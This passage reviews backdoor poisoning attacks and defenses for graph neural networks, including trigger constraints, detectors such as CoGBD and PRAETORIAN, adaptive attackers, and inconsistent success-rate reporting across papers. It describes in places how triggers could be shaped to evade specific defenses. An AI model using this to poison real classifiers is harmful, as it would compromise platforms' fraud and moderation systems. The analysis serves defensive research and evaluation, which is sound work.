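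Tests against RobustGCN are even less useful for judging the constraints, because RobustGCN doesn't stop GTA, which has none. Pan and Chen's results agree, but they aren't fully independent. On OGB-arxiv, their success rates and clean accuracies for GTA, UGBA and SPEAR match those of Ding and colleagues to the last digit, so Pan and Chen probably reused those figures.

### HeteroHBA and its authors' own defense

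HeteroHBA, the attack on graphs with several node types, combines several constraints. After generating a trigger's features $x$, it adjusts them to

$$\hat{x} = \sigma_{\text{clean}}\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \mu_{\text{clean}},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the current batch of triggers, and the other two values come from clean nodes of the same type. If a feature averages 8 with a standard deviation of 2 among triggers, and 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5 among clean nodes, a trigger value of 10 becomes 1.5.

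Two distributions can match on both of these statistics and still differ, for example if one has two peaks and the other has one. A final step is therefore meant to reduce the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions. But the printed formula compares the refined triggers with the generated ones instead of with clean nodes. Minimizing it would keep the triggers as they were, so an implementation needs to replace the generated triggers in the formula with clean node features.

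Gao and colleagues tested HeteroHBA against their own defense, Cluster-based Structural Defense (CSD), which takes node types into account, and report that the attack remains effective. This is some evidence that the triggers don't stand out structurally, but the same team designed both the attack and the defense, and its main aim was to demonstrate an attack.

HeteroHBA's constraints also leave the edge between trigger and target in place, so the argument behind RIGBD still applies.

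### CoGBD: a search for nodes that don't fit their neighbors

Pan and Chen designed CoGBD to find feature triggers as well as attached ones. They start from the premise that both kinds make a node fit its neighborhood less well, because an attached trigger changes the neighborhood and a feature trigger changes the node.

CoGBD uses the autoencoder that exposed the mismatch between DPGBA's trigger nodes and their neighbors. With $x_i$ for a node's features, $m_i$ for the combined features of its neighbors and hats for the rebuilt versions, the node's score is

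$$e_i = \|x_i-\hat{x}_i\|^2 + \alpha\|m_i-\hat{m}_i\|^2 + \beta\|x_i-\hat{m}_i\|^2.$$

The last term is large when a node's features differ from what the autoencoder predicts for its neighbors. CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the highest scores. It disconnects flagged nodes that have no labels, since these may be trigger nodes, and trains the classifier to be less confident in the labels of the other flagged nodes. Prune and OD lack this second response, which also works when the trigger is part of the node.

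The table shows attack success rates against a GCN without a defense and with CoGBD.

| Dataset | UGBA, no defense | UGBA, CoGBD | DPGBA, no defense | DPGBA, CoGBD | SPEAR, no defense | SPEAR, CoGBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 99.63% | 0.00% | 96.61% | 0.00% | 97.27% | 0.00% |
| Pubmed | 99.52% | 1.12% | 99.03% | 0.00% | 92.84% | 7.27% |
| Flickr | 98.83% | 0.00% | 99.98% | 0.00% | 100.00% | 0.00% |
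| OGB-arxiv | 99.14% | 2.88% | 96.75% | 0.06% | 96.56% | 0.00% |

On clean graphs, CoGBD costs less than one point of accuracy on every dataset.

SPEAR is the easiest of the three attacks to find. CoGBD flagged all of SPEAR's poisoned nodes on all four datasets. On OGB-arxiv, removing any one of the three terms from CoGBD's score left SPEAR's success rate below 1% but raised UGBA's to between 43% and 56%. UGBA's similarity constraint seems to hide its triggers from simpler versions of this check.

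CoGBD found all of SPEAR's nodes even on Flickr, where those nodes are almost as similar to their neighbors as clean nodes are. Unlike cosine similarity, the squared errors in CoGBD's score depend on the magnitude of the feature values, so large trigger values may explain why CoGBD detects SPEAR there.

Finding every poisoned node is less impressive when the defense also flags so many clean ones. On OGB-arxiv, CoGBD flags 3% of the training graph, which is more than 4,000 nodes, but SPEAR poisoned only 565. At least 86% of the flagged nodes are therefore clean. CoGBD limits the effect of these false positives by weighting each node according to its score, but an investigator couldn't assume that a flagged node was poisoned.

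The printed formula for these weights also seems to have the wrong sign. It gives nodes with large errors low suspiciousness, contrary to Pan and Chen's explanation. With their typical settings, a node two standard deviations above the mean error would get a suspiciousness of about 0.02 instead of 0.98.

#### What the proof assumes about the attacker

Pan and Chen present a theorem that any effective backdoor lowers the average similarity between poisoned nodes and their neighbors. For feature triggers, they split the change to a node's features into a part that pushes the prediction toward the target class and a remainder that doesn't. They assume that the first part points away from the neighbors' features and that the attacker has no reason to offset this with the remainder.

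An attacker who knows about CoGBD has a reason to keep the node similar to its neighbors, and can do so without weakening the push toward the target class. Suppose the neighbors' average features are (1, 0) and the push is (−0.5, 1). Adding the push to the node's features lowers their inner product with the neighbors' average, the similarity measure in the proof, by 0.5. If the attacker also adds (0.5, 0.25), which is at right angles to the push, the total change is (0, 1.25), which pushes just as strongly toward the target class without lowering the inner product.

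This might not get past CoGBD, which also checks whether the features look normal. But the theorem doesn't rule out that it could, and Pan and Chen didn't test an attacker who adapts to their defense. They varied only the budget. With between 113 and 1,017 poisoned nodes on OGB-arxiv, no attack succeeded more than 6.1% of the time.

### PRAETORIAN: a search for influence

Yang and colleagues built PRAETORIAN around the fact that a trigger must influence its target. They argue that an attacker can get this influence from a few powerful trigger nodes or from several nodes working together, and that both methods leave traces.

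To find powerful nodes, PRAETORIAN trains a classifier on the poisoned graph, hides one node's features at a time and measures how much the predictions for its neighbors change. This external-influence score is

$$S_{\text{ext}}(i) = \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \big[\mathrm{KL}(y_j \,\|\, \bar{y}_j) + \mathrm{JS}(y_j \,\|\, \bar{y}_j)\big],$$

where $y_j$ and $\bar{y}_j$ are neighbor $j$'s class probabilities before and after. KL and JS are two standard measures of the difference between probability distributions. With two classes, a change in the first class's probability from 0.9 to 0.2 adds about 1.42 to the sum, while a change from 0.9 to 0.85 adds only 0.014.

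To find nodes that work together, PRAETORIAN uses the masked autoencoder that identified DPGBA's repetitive triggers. A node gets a higher internal-correlation score when its masked features are easier to predict from its surroundings. PRAETORIAN combines the two scores, looks for a gap between suspicious and ordinary nodes, and trains the final classifier to unlearn the labels of the suspicious ones. If there is no clear gap, it leaves the model unchanged.

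The next table shows attack success rates with each score alone and with both.

| Dataset | UGBA, internal | UGBA, external | UGBA, both | DPGBA, internal | DPGBA, external | DPGBA, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1.87% | 3.20% | 0.89% | 0.17% | 19.13% | 0.17% |
| Pubmed | 54.40% | 4.08% | 3.67% | 3.72% | 88.13% | 2.24% |
| Flickr | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.08% | 31.70% | 0.00% |
| OGB-arxiv | 0.16% | 99.06% | 0.05% | 0.02% | 92.65% | 0.00% |

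Without a defense, all of these success rates were above 91%. DPGBA often escapes the external score, probably because hiding one trigger node leaves the others active. But its triggers are so predictable that the internal score is enough to detect them. UGBA escapes one score on Pubmed and the other on OGB-arxiv, but never both at once.

#### A theorem with a gap

Yang and colleagues also give a proof that an attack must produce at least one of the two signals. Suppose each of two trigger nodes alone raises the target class's score by 1, but together they raise it by 5. The individual effects account for 2 of the 5, and the interaction accounts for the other 3. More generally, if the total effect is at least $\Theta$, one of the two parts must be at least $\Theta/2$, since two smaller parts would add up to less than $\Theta$.

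This is true, but PRAETORIAN measures how predictable the trigger nodes' features are, not the interaction itself. Nodes with unpredictable features could still interact strongly. Yang and colleagues describe their scores as practical substitutes for the quantities in the theorem, so the support for PRAETORIAN comes from the experiments.

#### Some triggers may work without the backdoor

These attacks can still succeed after most of the poisoned nodes are removed. In one ablation, Yang and colleagues removed the nodes that PRAETORIAN had detected, which included about 95% of the poisoned nodes, and retrained the classifier normally, without the unlearning step. The average success rate across SBA, GTA, UGBA and DPGBA fell only from 85.0% to 66.1%.

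The remaining poisoned nodes may explain some of this, but many triggers probably also work as evasion attacks on a nearly clean model. Results for DPGBA also hint at this. When Yang and colleagues applied Prune only during training, DPGBA still succeeded 90.9% of the time on OGB-arxiv. In Ding and colleagues' test, it never succeeded under Prune. If pruning disconnected the triggers during training in both tests, Yang and colleagues' network had little chance to learn from them.

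Pan and Chen note that DPGBA's triggers resemble the surroundings of target-class nodes, so even a model trained on a cleaned graph can respond to them. Requiring triggers to look normal may encourage this, because an attacker who can't use unusual features has to rely more on features that the network already associates with the target class.

### Attackers who know the defense

Unlike Pan and Chen, Yang and colleagues tested their defense against several attackers who adapt to it. The most successful used single-node triggers, which leave no pattern among trigger nodes to detect. This attacker also poisoned only nodes that already belonged to the target class, so that removing the trigger would change their predictions less. The table shows the results on Cora with ten poisoned nodes.

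| Constraint on the single-node trigger | Success rate, no defense | Success rate, PRAETORIAN | Trigger nodes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity (UGBA) | 92.2% | 6.8% | 84% |
| Normal distribution (DPGBA) | 53.7% | 18.1% | 26% |
| Both | 21.6% | 13.9% | 18% |

The constraints hide triggers from PRAETORIAN, which misses most of the DPGBA triggers and even more of those that satisfy both constraints. But attacks with better-hidden triggers succeed less often, even without a defense. Poisoning more nodes doesn't solve this problem, because with 160 poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN detects 87% of the combined attack's trigger nodes and reduces its success rate to 0.6%.

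Another attacker added heavy random noise to the trigger features to make them unpredictable. To reach an 80% success rate against PRAETORIAN on Cora, this attacker needed at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at least ten points. On Pubmed, clean accuracy could fall by as little as two points, although Yang and colleagues present the Cora result as a general dilemma for attackers. The Pubmed attack still needed about 640 poisoned nodes or 50 nodes per trigger, which a simple check of node degrees might reveal.

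Yang and colleagues also tried weakening the triggers during training and using them at full strength only at test time. With SBA as the base attack, the success rate was 73% to 91% without a defense and 0% with PRAETORIAN.

None of these attackers used a feature trigger, and PRAETORIAN might miss one. Its external score measures a node's effect on its neighbors, but a feature trigger mainly affects the node that carries it. Its internal score is meant to find nodes that are easy to predict from their surroundings, but SPEAR's changes often make a node fit its surroundings less well.

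CoGBD does the opposite and looks for nodes that are hard to reconstruct. To evade it, a feature trigger would have to fit with the node's neighbors and avoid large values, which would remove much of what makes SPEAR effective with so few features. Neither study tested such a trigger.

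## How attack success is measured and why scores disagree

Most published scores follow the protocol of Dai and colleagues, who attach triggers to half of the held-out nodes and keep the other half clean. In the training graph, 10% of the nodes have labels and another 10% are used for validation. The target class is always class 0. Dai and colleagues attack GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT five times each and report the average of the 15 runs.

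Later papers changed parts of this protocol. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* tests mainly on a GCN, while Xing and colleagues use each class as the target in turn and average the results. Some differences in scores between papers therefore come from how the attacks were evaluated.

### Nodes that would get the target class anyway

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered nodes that the model puts in the target class, including those it would have put there without a trigger. On Pubmed, Dai and colleagues report 30.43% for SBA-Samp and 31.96% for SBA-Gen. The right baseline for these scores is the share of the same nodes that the model puts in the target class without triggers. Random guessing among three classes would score 33.3%, which is the wrong baseline because a trained model doesn't guess.

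Suppose a fifth of the nodes belong to the target class. If the model correctly classifies 85% of these and wrongly assigns 4% of the other nodes to the target class, the baseline is 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 4% = 20.2%. Dai and colleagues don't report a baseline, but SBA-Samp, SBA-Gen and GTA all score about 22% on Pubmed under Prune+LD. Such different attacks are unlikely to keep the same number of working triggers, so 22% is probably close to the baseline.

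With a baseline $b$, the attack's net effect is

$$\frac{\text{ASR} - b}{1 - b}.$$

For $b = 22\%$, this gives 11% for SBA-Samp, 13% for SBA-Gen and 90% for UGBA. The correction matters most for weak attacks and for attacks that a defense has nearly stopped. Its size also depends on the dataset. On Flickr, both SBA variants score 0.00%, so the model almost never predicts class 0 there and the baseline must be close to zero.

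#### Which papers leave out the target class?

A simple remedy is to leave nodes that already belong to the target class out of the attack success rate (ASR). Chen, Peng and colleagues go further and count only nodes whose prediction changes to the target class. The README for Dai and colleagues' code lists the scripts that run the attacks but doesn't define ASR.

Many of the Cora scores in *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* correspond to a whole number of nodes out of 271, such as 43.17% (117/271) and 86.72% (235/271). Half of Cora's held-out nodes is about 271, which suggests that the paper's ASR includes the target class. The scores also look like results from single runs, although the paper describes averages over five.

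Yang and colleagues' Cora scores instead fit five runs with 225 or 230 target nodes each. UGBA's 94.13%, for example, is 1,059 out of 1,125. Yang and colleagues apparently excluded about 40 nodes that belonged to the target class. Excluding such nodes would also explain why SBA scores only 3.35% under Prune on Pubmed in their tests.

If a score includes nodes from the target class, a result near zero needs an explanation. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that GTA scores 28.10% on Pubmed under Prune but 0.03% under outlier detection (OD). The calculation may count every removed trigger as a failed attack, as with Zhang and Dai's exact zeros.

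A defense that trains the model to avoid the target class can also push the ASR below the baseline. RIGBD trains the model this way, and GTA's ASR against it on Cora is 0.00%. The trigger then makes the model misclassify real members of the target class, which would show up if the test included them. An attacker could use this to keep a malicious account from being classified as "malicious".

#### Triggers on a clean model

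The baseline doesn't separate the backdoor's effect from evasion. Doing so requires testing the triggers on a model that never saw them in training. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* includes this test for DPGBA. Without this training, the triggers' success rate was 34.72% on Cora and 5.4% on OGB-arxiv, compared with 97.72% and 95.63% on backdoored models. Most of DPGBA's success on these datasets therefore comes from poisoning.

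The paper compares the clean-model scores with 14.29% and 2.5%, which are one divided by the number of classes. As on Pubmed, the better comparison would be the clean model's predictions for the same nodes without triggers. We can't tell how much of the 34.72% is evasion without that comparison.

### Triggers that affect each other's targets

Chen, Li and colleagues, who introduced HGBA, object that some studies, including the paper that introduced DPGBA, attach triggers to many test nodes at once. Each prediction can then depend on several triggers.

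In the earlier ring example, we assume a linearized two-layer GCN in which each ordinary node's features favor the correct class by 1 and each trigger node's features favor the target class by 2. The table shows the result for one target node.

| | Only this node has a trigger | Every node on the ring has a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Total weight of ordinary nodes | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Total weight of trigger nodes | 0.27 | 0.44 |
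| Support for the correct class | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Support for the target class | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Prediction | Correct class | Target class |

The same trigger scores 0% when the researcher tests one node at a time and 100% when all nodes carry triggers at once. Interference can also lower the score.

Chen, Li and colleagues avoid this by testing one node at a time, which would take about 17,000 separate tests on OGB-arxiv. In a two-layer GCN, targets at least three hops apart can't affect each other, so a researcher can test them together and get the same result.

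They demonstrated the problem on heterogeneous graphs, so its size on the usual datasets is uncertain. If a tenth of all nodes carry triggers, the average node has about 0.4 triggered neighbors on Cora and 1.4 on OGB-arxiv. Dai and colleagues don't specify in their protocol description whether they attach the triggers at the same time.

The right method depends on the threat. Testing one node at a time suits an attack meant to change the prediction for a single account. If an attacker targets thousands of accounts at once, testing the nodes together is more appropriate because the interference is part of the attack.

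### A small budget depends on the denominator

Dai and colleagues stress that UGBA poisons only 160 of OGB-arxiv's 169,000 nodes. But a network learns from labeled nodes, which are a small part of the graph. The table compares the number of poisoned nodes with three totals, assuming that 10% of the training graph is labeled.

| Dataset | Poisoned nodes | Relative to all nodes | Relative to the training graph | Relative to honest labels |
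|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 | 0.37% | 0.46% | 4.6% |
| Pubmed | 40 | 0.20% | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Flickr | 80 | 0.09% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 | 0.09% | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| OGB-arxiv | 565 | 0.33% | 0.42% | 4.2% |

If the labeled set is instead 10% of the whole dataset, the last column becomes 3.7% for Cora and, with 160 poisoned nodes, 0.9% for OGB-arxiv.

The false labels make up an even larger share of the target class's labels. If OGB-arxiv's 40 classes were equally large, each would have about 340 honest labels. An additional 160 false labels would make up about a third of the target class's total, and 565 would outnumber the honest ones. A defender who counts the labels in each class might notice the increase. The damage could easily go unnoticed in clean accuracy, because misclassifying every node in a class that makes up 2.5% of the graph lowers accuracy by only 2.5 percentage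 points.

Other papers use different denominators. Ding and colleagues give the budget as a share of the training graph's nodes. *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (2024), whose attack changes labels but not the graph, gives it as a share of the training set, which is 20% of all nodes. On Cora, a 1% budget is about 22 nodes in the first paper and five in the second.

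Chen, Li and colleagues measure how much an attack changes the graph by counting the nodes and edges it adds. A trigger of three fully linked nodes with one link to the target counts as seven, while HGBA's single edge counts as one. The count excludes false labels, although HGBA also needs one for every poisoned node.

### Conflicting results for the same attack and defense

The largest disagreement is over OD. The table gives attack success rates on Pubmed under this defense.

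| Study | Poisoned nodes | GTA | UGBA | DPGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Dai | 40 | 0% | 0% | 91.8% |
| *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* | 160 | 0.03% | 0.01% | 91.32% |
| Ding and colleagues | About 158 | 85.39% | 20.84% | 91.99% |
| Yang and colleagues | 40 | 94.85% | 52.33% | 92.79% |

The studies agree on DPGBA but disagree on the two attacks that OD should stop. The first two studies come from the same group, so neither independently confirms the other.

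Zhang and Dai got 0% for GTA both with a GCN alone and when averaging over three architectures, so the choice of network doesn't explain the gap.

The results may depend on when the defender applies OD. Zhang and Dai filter the graph during both training and testing, while Yang and colleagues filter it only during training. But in Yang and colleagues' tests, filtering during training was enough to reduce GTA's success rate to 0% on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, although it also reduced clean accuracy on OGB-arxiv from 62.66% to 38.90%. On Pubmed, the detector may therefore have missed the triggers in the training graph.

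The cutoff could explain part of Ding and colleagues' result. Under OD, they poisoned 1% of the nodes in the training graph and used three trigger nodes for each, so trigger nodes made up about 2.9% of the enlarged graph. If they kept Zhang and Dai's rule of removing the worst 3%, the filter would miss some trigger nodes on Pubmed if it removed more than about 13 clean nodes. But GTA did even better in Yang and colleagues' test, although they poisoned only 40 nodes.

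Differences in the triggers are a more likely cause. GTA doesn't limit the size of its features, so different training settings can produce triggers that are more or less conspicuous. The number of trigger nodes that OD removed would help test this explanation, but neither Ding and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues report it. Both also found that GTA often survived OD on Cora, with success rates of 44.00% and 98.49%. Zhang and Dai's claim that simple outlier detection eliminates GTA's triggers therefore doesn't hold reliably on the smaller datasets.

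#### Does Prune stop DPGBA?

Ding and colleagues found that Prune reduces DPGBA's success rate to 16.97% on Cora and 0.00% on OGB-arxiv. *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* reports 91.82% and 90.47% on the same datasets, and Yang and colleagues, who prune only during training, report 91.74% and 90.86%.

Pan and Chen's similarity measurements support Ding and colleagues' result on OGB-arxiv, because the similarity scores of DPGBA's trigger nodes there were far below Dai and colleagues' pruning threshold. The other studies may have used a lower threshold or produced different triggers. Without published thresholds and counts of removed trigger edges, the evidence that DPGBA fails against Prune is weaker than Ding and colleagues' 0.00% suggests.

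Results for RIGBD vary just as much. The paper that introduced the defense reports that RIGBD cuts GTA's success rate on OGB-arxiv to 0.01%, while Ding and colleagues report 53.56% and Yang and colleagues report 94.64%.

#### Copying errors and unstable averages

Ding and colleagues' paper also reports inconsistent success rates for SBA-Gen. Its introductory table lists 12.91% under OD on OGB-arxiv, but the main results list 40.03% and give 12.91% as the rate for SBA-Samp. The introductory table also lists 40.03% for SBA-Gen under GNNGuard, where a later table lists 39.76%. Someone probably copied two numbers into the wrong places, and 40.03% is the more likely result for OD.

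Averages over architectures can hide larger differences. The next table shows GTA's success rates on OGB-arxiv without a defense.

| Study | Poisoned nodes | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | 160 | 75.2% | 94.3% | 55.5% |
| Ding and colleagues | About 677 | 74.99% | 1.72% | 96.67% |

GTA nearly always succeeded against GAT in one study and almost never in the other, although the second study poisoned more nodes. In Ding and colleagues' tests, SBA-Gen succeeded against GAT 94.86% of the time, so even the ranking of the attacks depends on which neural network is attacked.

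SBA's reputation as a weak attack also depends on how it is implemented. Both SBA variants scored 0% on Flickr in tests by Dai and colleagues and by Zhang and Dai, but Yang and colleagues report 90.02% for SBA with the same number of poisoned nodes as Zhang and Dai. Yang and colleagues gave the trigger nodes random features and tuned each attack before testing the defenses, but they don't test which of these choices made the difference.

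#### Few independent replications

Some papers seem to have reused old figures, so their matching results don't count as replication. For GTA and UGBA under Prune, *Robustness Inspired Graph Backdoor Defense* and Dai and colleagues' paper have eight pairs of success rate and clean accuracy in common, and six are identical to the last digit, even though the later paper used more poisoned nodes and only a GCN, while the earlier one averaged over three architectures. Ding and colleagues' results for SBA on Cora also match Dai and colleagues' under Prune and Zhang and Dai's under OD.

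A shared benchmark would make scores easier to compare. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) provides a common framework and code for testing attacks and defenses on GNNs, though it focuses on adversarial attacks in general. It notes that a model's initial weights can also affect how robust it appears, which is another reason to report the spread across runs. A backdoor benchmark should also fix the triggers, so that defenders can test their methods on the same poisoned graphs instead of generating new ones with slightly different settings.

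### How realistic are the tests?

*DMGNN* (2024), another paper on backdoor defense, uses the same four datasets as Dai and colleagues. Three of them are citation networks, although the papers mostly cite fraud and social networks as motivation. To attach a trigger to a paper in a citation network, an attacker would have to publish new papers or alter the citation records. Because the split is random, the target nodes also come from the same period as the training nodes, whereas a deployed model has to classify accounts that join later and may behave differently.

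Chen, Li and colleagues simulated one kind of change in a live network by adding noise to the features of test nodes and their neighbors. On ACM, with the heterogeneous graph neural network HetGNN as the victim, the success rates of most attacks with tailored triggers fell a lot. DPGBA's rate stayed high, and the rate for SBA, which uses fixed triggers, fell only a little. The noise didn't change any links, so the test covers only some of the changes that occur in a live network.

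The attacker's control over labels is an even stronger assumption. Dai and colleagues' example of false user reports is plausible if a platform accepts reports without checking them. But if moderators check a random 5% of the new labels and recognize every false one they see, they would find at least one of ten false labels 40% of the time, and at least one of 160 almost every time. One false report wouldn't reveal a backdoor, but it could lead moderators to examine related reports. Clean-label attacks avoid this check because they don't use false labels.

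All of these studies test their attacks on stored datasets rather than deployed systems, so the researchers can add any node, set its features and assign its label. On a real platform, limits on new accounts, moderation and regular retraining could all weaken an attack, and the published success rates don't include these effects.
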